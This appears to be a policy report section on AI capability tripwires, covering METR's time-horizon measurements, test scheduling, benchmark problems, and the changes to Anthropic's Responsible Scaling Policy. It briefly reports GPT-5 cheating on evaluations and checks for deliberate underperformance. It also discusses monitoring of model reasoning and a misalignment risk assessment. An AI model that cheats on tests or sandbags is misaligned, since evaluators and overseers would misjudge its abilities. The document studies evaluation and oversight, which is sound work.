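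A deadline works better than a tripwire for any protection that takes longer to build than the tripwire's lead time. But planners then have to agree on a date again, which if-then commitments were meant to avoid. Developers can limit the disagreement by separating the slow work from the burdensome restrictions. Security against the most capable attackers takes years to build, so that work has to start before any tripwire is crossed. Developers can also build a system for screening customers in advance and leave it off until a model comes close to the dangerous capability.

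## Monitoring indicators as models improve

Even a well-placed tripwire gives warning only if someone tests the right model in time and tells the people who have to respond. Each time a developer trains a new model or changes an existing one, testers compare its results with the tripwire and report them.

### Who tests what, and when

Developers can schedule tests in several ways, and each leaves a different gap.

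| When the tests happen | What they can catch | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| On fixed dates | Gains from better tools and prompts for an existing model | A model that the company trains and uses between two dates |
| After a set increase in training compute | A much larger model, however soon it arrives | Gains from cheap fine-tuning or longer reasoning |
| Before public release | Abilities that the public could misuse | Theft, and anything the model does inside the company |
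| Before internal use | Abilities that could do harm inside the company | Abilities that staff discover only by working with the model |

Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. An indicator that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold between annual assessments. They suggest following several indicators in real time, including time horizons, scores on private tests and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them.

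Developers know most about their own models, but outsiders such as METR, Apollo Research and government institutes in Britain and the United States also test them. METR warns that its limited capacity may lead it to measure a public model some time after release, or not at all. According to Mother Jones, companies decide who gets access to unreleased models, although state laws and agreements with the White House are slowly starting to require independent audits. Anthropic says it is letting six people from METR visit its offices and talk to its researchers much as its own employees can.

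The last step, telling the public, can fail even when evaluators have good access. To study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR saw internal test scores, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes terms that let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR submitted about 100 pages, but the public version lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

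### How a reading goes wrong

A test saturates when the best models pass nearly all of it, leaving better models little room to score higher. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. METR's time horizons ran into this problem early in 2026. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even an expanded set had relatively few tasks that the newest models failed.

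With so few failures, the point where the success curve crosses 50% depends on a handful of long tasks. METR measures the resulting uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of its tasks and recalculating the time horizon. METR (2026) estimates a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval from 5 to 66 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. A developer with a tripwire at 40 hours couldn't have told whether Opus 4.6 had crossed it or was still three doublings below.

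Test questions that leak into training data push scores up. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers have found questions from widely used benchmarks in training data. Suppose a model can answer 40% of a test's questions without having seen them, but a fifth of the questions have leaked and it has memorised the answers. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52%, which could set off a tripwire at 50% even though its real ability is below that threshold. Testers can look for leaks by comparing scores on the public questions with scores on new, private ones of the same difficulty. Sarma and colleagues recommend keeping some questions under strict access controls and replacing others every month.

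Weak prompting, poor tools and small token budgets make tests underestimate a model. In the simulated network attack described earlier, a tenfold larger token budget improved performance by up to 59%. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, guesses that AI companies run their own models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. If that is even roughly right, testers with an ordinary budget can learn little about what a company's own agents can do.

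A model that recognises a test might also fail on purpose, or cheat. METR looked for both before OpenAI released GPT-5. It used another AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning, and OpenAI filled in a checklist about whether anything could make the results misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, but METR found many cases of cheating in the review. Testers who missed the cheating would have overestimated the model's ability. The method depends on the model writing down its real reasons, and METR expected that extending it to more capable models would take considerable work.

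Outsiders cannot use even a perfect test on a model they don't know exists. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and that staff were using unreleased models in their research. In the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic estimated that its progress had sped up 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate of 1.9 times is higher because it includes the newer unreleased models. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there had been one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. METR published its figure on November 5, about four months after the first of the three models finished training, which by METR's own estimate is long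 enough for time horizons to double.

### METR's findings of November 2026

On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. That increase is about 4.75 doublings in 20 months, an average of one every 4.2 months. Growth therefore seems to have sped up, although METR also added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones.

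The 27-hour figure applies to tasks whose answers a computer can check. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. They were also improving at work that is harder to score, but from a lower level. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff didn't consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

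The difference arises because developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest when a program can check them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. This matters for forecasts of automated research because an AI that replaced a research team would also have to decide which experiments are worth running.

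METR's estimate of the doubling time is much more robust than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. METR times people on its tasks and treats the average of their successful attempts as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for failed attempts, small numbers of attempts, and tasks that nobody had completed and for which METR had to estimate a time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, counting people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For the latest result of 27 hours, that would mean a range of 12 to 62 hours.

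An error of this kind multiplies every model's time horizon by the same amount, so it moves the whole trend up or down and changes when it crosses a tripwire, but doesn't change its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would move the crossing date by a little over four months at the current pace. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one bias that would affect the slope. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, they would have finished those tasks faster than the people who did the easier ones would have, and METR would have underestimated both the longest time horizons and the speed of growth.

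Doublings in task length may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long 228 tasks take people with how 26 AI models performed on them. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but above 30 minutes the difficulty rose steadily with each doubling. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Rapid progress on tasks under 30 minutes is a poor guide to progress on longer ones. This is less of a problem for a trend based only on recent models, which are all well past the 30-minute mark.

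Measurement gets harder as tasks get longer, mostly because METR needs people to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the hours needed to keep the same number of tasks ahead of the best models would grow about tenfold each year. A new set whose longest tasks were eight times the current time horizon would last three doublings, or 11 months, and the next model would come out before some of the people had finished their tasks.

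### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR's tasks are a proxy for research, and AI companies have begun to publish figures on actual research. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic disclosed Claude's share of its code. A September post on the pace of Anthropic's AI development gave the share of research that Claude led, and METR supplied the staff reports and the measured speed-up. Google DeepMind and OpenAI published their own figures in the autumn.

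| Indicator | Anthropic | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by AI | Over 90% in September | Most production code at Google DeepMind |
| Research led by AI | 26% in August, up from under 1% in February | About 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute |
| Research tasks of two to four hours that AI completes alone | No comparable figure | 46% at OpenAI in October, up from 23% in March |
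| Staff's own estimate of their productivity | 12 times as high with the best internal model | No comparable figure |
| Speed-up in overall progress | 1.9 times | No significant speed-up at Google DeepMind |

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest indicator to measure and probably the least informative, because a company could let AI write all its routine code without making discoveries any faster. The share of research that AI leads is more closely related to the danger, but Anthropic's estimate relies on ratings by its own models. METR considered the staff's twelvefold figure very weak evidence. It came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort, and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster to the same degree.

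That last gap can be large. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at half of their work and no faster at the rest, the total time falls to 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54% of what it was, so they work only about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even infinitely fast help with that half would only double their speed.

The measured speed-up is the most relevant indicator, but also the most fragile. It compares two growth rates in Anthropic's index of test scores, and METR warns that the earlier one may have been unusually low. If the normal rate were 20% higher than the one METR used, the speed-up would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. The index also consists of easily checked tasks, on which AI has improved most. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up, but Naam notes that some of Anthropic's earlier gains came from catching up with its rivals. Naam also cites the economists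 Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration.

Google DeepMind's report suggests the opposite. Its internal index rose at a steady rate, and the company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in late November the head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two companies may differ, or their separate indexes may measure different things. An outside evaluator with the same access to both could find out. Sarma and colleagues want companies to agree on standard measurements, but expect each to hesitate because being the only one to publish could help its competitors or attract regulators.

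Anthropic's own tripwire shows why the precision matters. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that point. METR's interval, 1.5 to 2.8, includes 2. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company seemed to have crossed the line, but someone who counts only the part of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI gets about 1.7 and could disagree. A tripwire for such a noisy indicator needs a rule for doubtful cases. Anthropic should already be acting if the rule is to act once the top of the interval passes 2, but it may have to wait a long time if the bottom must pass 2 first.

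OpenAI's data suggest that an indicator can appear to grow quickly or slowly depending on the success rate the forecaster chooses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October, agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a METR-style curve to each month's two figures gives a 50% time horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, but an 80% time horizon that grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. These numbers are rough, because each curve has just two points and the 80% figures lie well outside the data, but they help to explain how Naam can see slow progress where others see rapid progress. Naam uses the 80% level, and estimates a time horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and broken tools, and nine minutes at Google.

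The right level for a tripwire on automated research depends on how much checking the work needs. A company can use an agent that fails half the time if the failures are easy to discard. Success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. An average over all tasks could rise simply because researchers gave agents more monitoring to do.

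### Warnings from inside training

All these indicators describe models that already exist. A signal during training could come early enough for the developer to stop training. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested whether such an early signal is possible for one small, well-understood ability.

The ability comes from an induction head, a circuit in a language model that continues repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and A appears again, the circuit predicts B. It builds on a simpler circuit, the previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. Howe proposed watching for the previous-token head and using it to forecast the induction head.

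Howe trained 30 tiny models with identical settings and different random starting points. The copying ability appeared abruptly, after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps (updates to the model's weights). The simpler circuit crossed its alarm level a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the length of training. Models that formed this circuit early also learned to copy early, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). An alarm based on the model's prediction error ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it was detecting the change as it happened.

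To measure false alarms, Howe also trained 15 models that couldn't learn to copy. Ten were trained on text without repetition, and five had only one layer, which is too few for an induction head. The alarm did not go off for any of them. Howe then set the rule, including a 300-step forecast window, and tested it on new models. The ability to copy appeared inside the window in all ten wider models and in nine of ten models that learned a different artificial language.

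The rule failed when Howe deliberately tried to break it. When models that couldn't learn to copy were trained on a language where looking at the previous word was useful in itself, the simpler circuit still formed and set off a false alarm in all ten. Requiring an early sign of copying behaviour at the same time removed these false alarms. The delay between the alarm and the ability also depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, made the delay 2.27 times as long. Howe found that the ability usually appeared at about 1.19 times the number of training steps at which the alarm went off, and a new rule based on this ratio worked on all five models in a further blind test.

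The corrected alarm gave no false alarms in 33 models that couldn't learn the ability. That is a good result, but even if the true rate of false alarms were almost 9%, a test of 33 models would still produce none about one time in 20.

Howe doesn't claim the method is ready for frontier models. The experiment covers one harmless ability in models small enough to train on a single consumer graphics card. Researchers already knew which circuit comes before an induction head, but nobody knows of such a circuit for most dangerous capabilities. A frontier developer usually trains one model at a time, so it has no set of 30 for calibrating the alarm and no matching models that can't learn the capability. In a separate experiment on small networks, the forecaster that best controlled false alarms stopped giving advance warning when Howe changed the training method, and AI companies change their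 methods constantly.

Some dangers also don't correspond to a single ability inside the model. Whether a novice can make a virus with AI help depends on the novice, the laboratory and the tools. Developers also often improve a model's performance after training by giving it better software. If Howe's ratio held for a dangerous capability that appeared at the end of a 90-day training run, the alarm would come about two weeks before the capability did. The developer could use that time to halt the run or lock down the weights, but would need to have built the safeguards already.

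## What developers did when thresholds came near

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each built a model and could not tell whether it had crossed a tripwire for dangerous biological capabilities. Both companies added stronger safeguards anyway. When Anthropic later came close to tripwires with more burdensome consequences, it rewrote its policy.

### The precautionary safeguards of 2025

Anthropic first published its tripwires in its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. Each capability threshold had a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 included stronger protection against theft of model weights, and filters to stop people with modest resources and expertise from getting help with chemical or biological weapons.

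Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4. The company said it had not determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. In one trial, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet.

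OpenAI followed in July, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as "High" capability. A model reaches that threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, and described its decision as precautionary. Earlier that year, it had said, based on its own biology tests, that its models were on the cusp of the threshold.

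Both companies acted without proof of danger because they couldn't rule it out. Anthropic (2026) described biology as a "zone of ambiguity" in a February post about its policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported didn't settle the matter, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time it ended.

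The safeguards were ready in time because Anthropic had started early. In October 2024, seven months before it needed the safeguards, the company outlined four layers of protection on its policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026): access controls, classifiers (AI filters) that screen questions and answers as they appear, slower monitoring of whole conversations, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks.

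Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces an October 2026 statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says that the filters block so many harmless questions that biologists joke about them, and that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. He also says that Anthropic has seen and blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons.

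According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. A tripwire can therefore lead a company to install a safeguard without ensuring that the safeguard works.

### Trouble with the thresholds

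Anthropic had been adjusting the policy almost from the start. After the first year it admitted that one round of tests had been three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. It responded to the delay by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that this would avoid rushed work. A longer interval also reduces the warning that a tripwire gives, as shown in the earlier calculation of lead times.

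In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also split its threshold for automated AI research in two. A model would cross the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

On May 14, 2025, shortly before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to protect against. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders, along with any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but relaxing a requirement days before it takes effect gives outsiders a reason to doubt the other requirements.

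The research threshold caused more difficulty. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with releasing the model under ASL-3 but thought the process was breaking down and might well give the wrong answer for the next generation.

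Crossing the AI R&D-4 threshold would have required Anthropic to publish an argument that it had addressed the risk of models pursuing their own aims. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It abolished the threshold two weeks later.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy on February 24, 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, compare it with version 2.2 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. These are the main differences:

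| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic would pause development and deployment | No promise to pause |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | At least ASL-3 safeguards, whatever competitors do |
| Protecting weights from state-backed thieves | Anthropic's own commitment at higher capability levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
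| AI that replaces an entry-level researcher | A written case that Anthropic has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No threshold |
| AI that makes two years of progress in one | Stricter safeguards, mostly undefined | Anthropic pursues goals from a public roadmap |

Anthropic's earlier promise to pause always had an exception. In the first version, it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed or was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. Under version 3.0, Anthropic starts with less protection and adds more if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

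In place of the old promises, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding safety goals that it grades itself on. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report, which estimates the overall danger from its models, including some used only internally. And it promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguard if the cost is comparable.

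Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected, so crossing or nearly crossing one didn't persuade governments or other companies to act. American politics had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels. Anthropic cited a RAND study that found that its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, was "currently not possible".

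### Was the change justified?

Holden Karnofsky, who helped invent this kind of policy in 2023 and later led the rewrite at Anthropic, argues that a public target is useful if it is ambitious but achievable. Blocking jailbreaks for a few dangerous subjects was such a target, and it made many parts of the company cooperate on work that some would otherwise have neglected. Protecting the weights from the most capable governments within a couple of years was not achievable unless Anthropic stopped developing AI, perhaps for years, so that target gave staff little idea of what to do next.

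Karnofsky also thinks the old policy gave people at Anthropic a strong incentive to find that a higher threshold hadn't been crossed, because everyone there knew that declaring it crossed could force the company to pause. He felt that pressure himself, though he doesn't believe that anyone made an unreasonable call. He doubts that a pause would have worked as a warning, because a company can lose the ability to show that its models are safe long before it can convince anyone else that they are dangerous. A company that pauses during that period may look alarmist while its competitors catch up.

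Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to see it more favourably. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. Using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot, so Williams and Freund prefer that it dropped the promise openly. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. But they expect the change to make the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely, because releasing one without adequate safeguards will now cause less of a scandal. They also worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will weaken theirs without publishing anything like a Risk Report. They think Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if it believes no company can solve the problem alone.

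In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accepts that an honest retreat is better than a secret one but still calls the retreat a broken promise. He quotes a senior Anthropic employee who had dismissed a critic for doubting that the policy committed the company to pausing. He also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and says Anthropic staff told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. People relied partly on such assurances when choosing jobs and deciding whether to support the company. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's attempt to govern itself over, and his second post on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

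These two views are more compatible than they sound. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still be held to account for breaking its promises. Karnofsky takes responsibility for the change but complains that people treated the policy as more binding than it was. The critics have the stronger case on that point, since Anthropic had called the policy a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

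The Anthropic employee Drake Thomas concedes that the company's early language deserves criticism, but sees a benefit in the failure. Companies tried precise if-then commitments voluntarily and learned how hard it is to choose sensible thresholds years ahead, before any government had written such thresholds into law. This is a fair point about thresholds, but it does less to excuse dropping the promise to pause, because pausing would have been just as great a sacrifice with perfect thresholds.

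### Judgements under the new policy

Anthropic has kept revising its thresholds. In May 2026, version 3.3 changed the definition of the higher biological threshold, which covers novel chemical and biological weapons, to fit the danger better. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold, which covers weapons that already exist. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that the tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump. Outsiders can't easily compare the November judgement with those made before the definition changed in May.

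Outside reviewers have criticised the reasoning more than the conclusions. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's first *Risk Report* didn't adequately support its conclusion. In its second *Risk Report* (2026), for August, the company argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned across all their behaviour. It raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

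Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

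This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. If the reviewers are right, the reassurance won't last long. Models that are safe because they can't do much will stop being safe as they improve, so Anthropic would need a tripwire that shows when the argument no longer holds.

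Anthropic's models may already have crossed the existing tripwire for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared in November with its study of Anthropic's research speed, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, while Anthropic didn't think they had. METR had seen far more evidence for this review than for the October one, but it reports that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it.

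The new reports have at least disclosed uncomfortable facts. In August Anthropic revealed that agents with access to sensitive resources had at one point run without monitoring or restrictions, and that it had trained a production model directly on misaligned behaviour. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz admits he was wrong to be sceptical of such reports, because they reveal so much. A company required to pause if it found too much risk would have had more reason to withhold such facts.

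### RAND's case against automatic tripwires

In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues had warned against expecting too much of tripwires. AI had already passed professional examinations, saturated benchmarks that were supposed to last for years and gained users very quickly, yet no single milestone had changed policy much. The review's explanation is that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. Sarma and colleagues therefore propose a set of indicators for continuing assessment, without automatic responses.

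| Area | What to monitor | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on unfamiliar problems | Scores on tests that resist memorisation | Whether current methods can produce real reasoning |
| Automated AI research | Share of research work that AI does, and its part in finding new directions | Whether AI will speed up its own development |
| Economic value | Productivity, depth of adoption and national statistics | How quickly new capabilities change the economy |
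| Computing investment | Cost of training, and whether more computing power still improves results | Whether larger models bring diminishing returns |
| Sensitive capabilities | Government assessments of cyber, biological and autonomous abilities | Whether models can act on what they know |

In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues described models as having broad knowledge in the last of these areas but limited ability to carry out complex operations alone. By April, Mythos Preview could sometimes complete the entire simulated network attack described earlier. The table was still useful because it identified the right thing to watch. But it sets no level at which anyone has to act, so an official could have followed it faithfully and done nothing.

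The milestones that Sarma and colleagues mention are weak evidence against tripwires. Nobody had promised to do anything when AI passed a bar examination, so it isn't surprising that nothing happened. The history of Anthropic's policy is a better test, and it supports two of their three explanations quite strongly, because Anthropic specified some thresholds badly, and its staff and METR disagreed about whether AI had reached one.

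Anthropic's handling of cyberattacks supports the third. Its policy never made cyber capability a formal category. The policy listed it only as "under active assessment", and version 3.0 dropped even that. Yet Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models that same month and kept them from the general public until June. Amodei says it probably lost a good part of a lead of several months by doing so. Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos* that the model could have given attackers previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic offered it to selected partners so that they could repair their software first. A tripwire written in 2023 would probably not have specified that response.

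But the danger in that case was unusually clear, and the decision depended on the judgement of one company's leaders. The biological safeguards suggest that a promise made in advance can help when the evidence is less clear. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better filters. It also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and that California, New York and the European Union now require developers to have such frameworks. Most of the evidence that the filters wouldn't otherwise exist comes from people at Anthropic, who have an interest in the policy's reputation. Still, two companies did expensive work because of a danger that neither could demonstrate, and no milestone on RAND's list led to as much.

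Sarma and colleagues still see a use for fixed levels, and recommend explicit triggers for reassessing plans, including AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself. They also want safety measures to start once somebody demonstrates a dangerous capability, before the model is on sale, but think workforce policies can wait for visible effects on jobs. The disagreement is about how much of the response to fix in advance.

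Fixing very little in advance is also risky. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes from TIME, worries that without clear thresholds the danger could rise slowly and never set off an alarm. A reassessment can also end with a decision to do nothing, and the people deciding will often be those who stand to lose from acting. A sensible compromise is to make the less burdensome steps automatic, such as further tests, an outside review and a public statement that the level has been reached, and to leave the more burdensome ones to judgement. Anthropic has moved partly in this direction. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with power over the company's board, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewer.

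### Three ways a tripwire can fail

A threshold is badly specified if people could measure everything perfectly and still disagree about whether AI had crossed it. Version 3.0 had this problem because it described one threshold as AI that would "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year". That could mean that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. The difference is large, since Anthropic's staff reported a far bigger gain in their own productivity than METR found in overall progress. Version 3.1 fixed the problem five weeks later, in April, by stating that Anthropic meant the speed of progress.

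Clearer threshold wording doesn't help when the evidence is ambiguous. Everyone now knows what the research threshold means, but METR and Anthropic still disagree about whether the July models reached it. Better tests would help, but they may not be ready in time for the models they were meant for. Until they are, the decision depends on how the company handles doubt. Anthropic treated doubt as a reason to act in biology, but in February 2026 it ruled that Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, even though it admitted its doubt was growing.

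The difference in cost probably explains some of that inconsistency. By the earlier rule, a company should act if the probability of danger is above C/(C + M), where C is the loss from acting needlessly and M is the loss from failing to act. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and M is 10. For safeguards with a C of 1, the cutoff is about 9%, so the company should install them. For a pause with a C of 30, the cutoff is 75%, so the same 30% chance doesn't justify pausing.

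A company's unwillingness to accept the consequences of crossing a threshold is therefore easy to mistake for a measurement problem, especially when that company also interprets the tests. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what the company would do if the result were clear. For ASL-3, Anthropic would have kept the safeguards it had already installed. For the higher levels, it has said it won't promise to pause even if a model has definitely crossed the threshold.

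Anthropic's defence is that stopping alone would achieve little, because its competitors would go on to build the same thing. In the formula, this lowers M. If a pause by one company prevents only 3 units of harm and the company still loses 30, it should act only if the probability is above 91%. If every competitor has to pause at the same time, the company keeps its position relative to them and might lose only 3 units, while the pause prevents the full 10 units of harm. It should then act above 23%, so the same 30% reading would be enough. These numbers are invented, but they show why better tests alone wouldn't lead Anthropic to restore the promise it dropped.

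## Forecast probabilities as triggers for regulation

Anthropic and METR disagreed about whether a model had already crossed a threshold. A regulator could act on a forecast instead of waiting for such disputes to end. Companies would have to add safeguards or stop work once the estimated probability of a disaster rose above a set level, even if no test had yet found a dangerous capability. The European Union has taken a small step in this direction by having companies forecast when their models will become more dangerous, and Jason Abaluck has proposed going much further.

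### The European Union's forecasting duty

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable general-purpose models to comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it divide each major risk into tiers of increasing danger. Under Measure 1.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their reasoning, including assumptions and uncertainties.

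These forecasts cover capabilities rather than harm. For example, a company whose best model could help a novice make a known biological weapon might have to forecast when it will have a model that could help an expert make a new kind. Because the company must also describe the safeguards it would need at each tier, officials can ask whether those will be ready in time. But under the code, the forecast has no automatic consequences.

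METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes a form for these estimates, with spaces for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Its sample tier for cyberattacks covers models that succeed at 50% of hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. If a company's best model can do this only for two-hour challenges, the length must double twice to reach the tier. If the company's middle estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months, but it thinks 2.5 or 7 is possible, it might enter 5, 7 and 14 months on the form. An official could then check new test results against that forecast every few months.

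The public documents of two leading companies contain no such dates. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its EU framework, describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, and loss of control. The full version may include estimated dates. OpenAI also promises to record the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting a model's risks might no longer hold, which is close to a conditional forecast but doesn't include a probability.

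Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) doesn't mention the code, so Google may have given officials a separate document. Its closest equivalent to a forecast is the "alert threshold", which is meant to show that a model could reach a dangerous level before Google's next full assessment. To set one, Google has to predict how much its models will improve in the meantime, but it doesn't publish that prediction. Google may test more often or adjust the threshold if progress speeds up. The alert matters most for automated research, because a model reaches one of Google's critical levels only after it "has been used" to speed up progress substantially.

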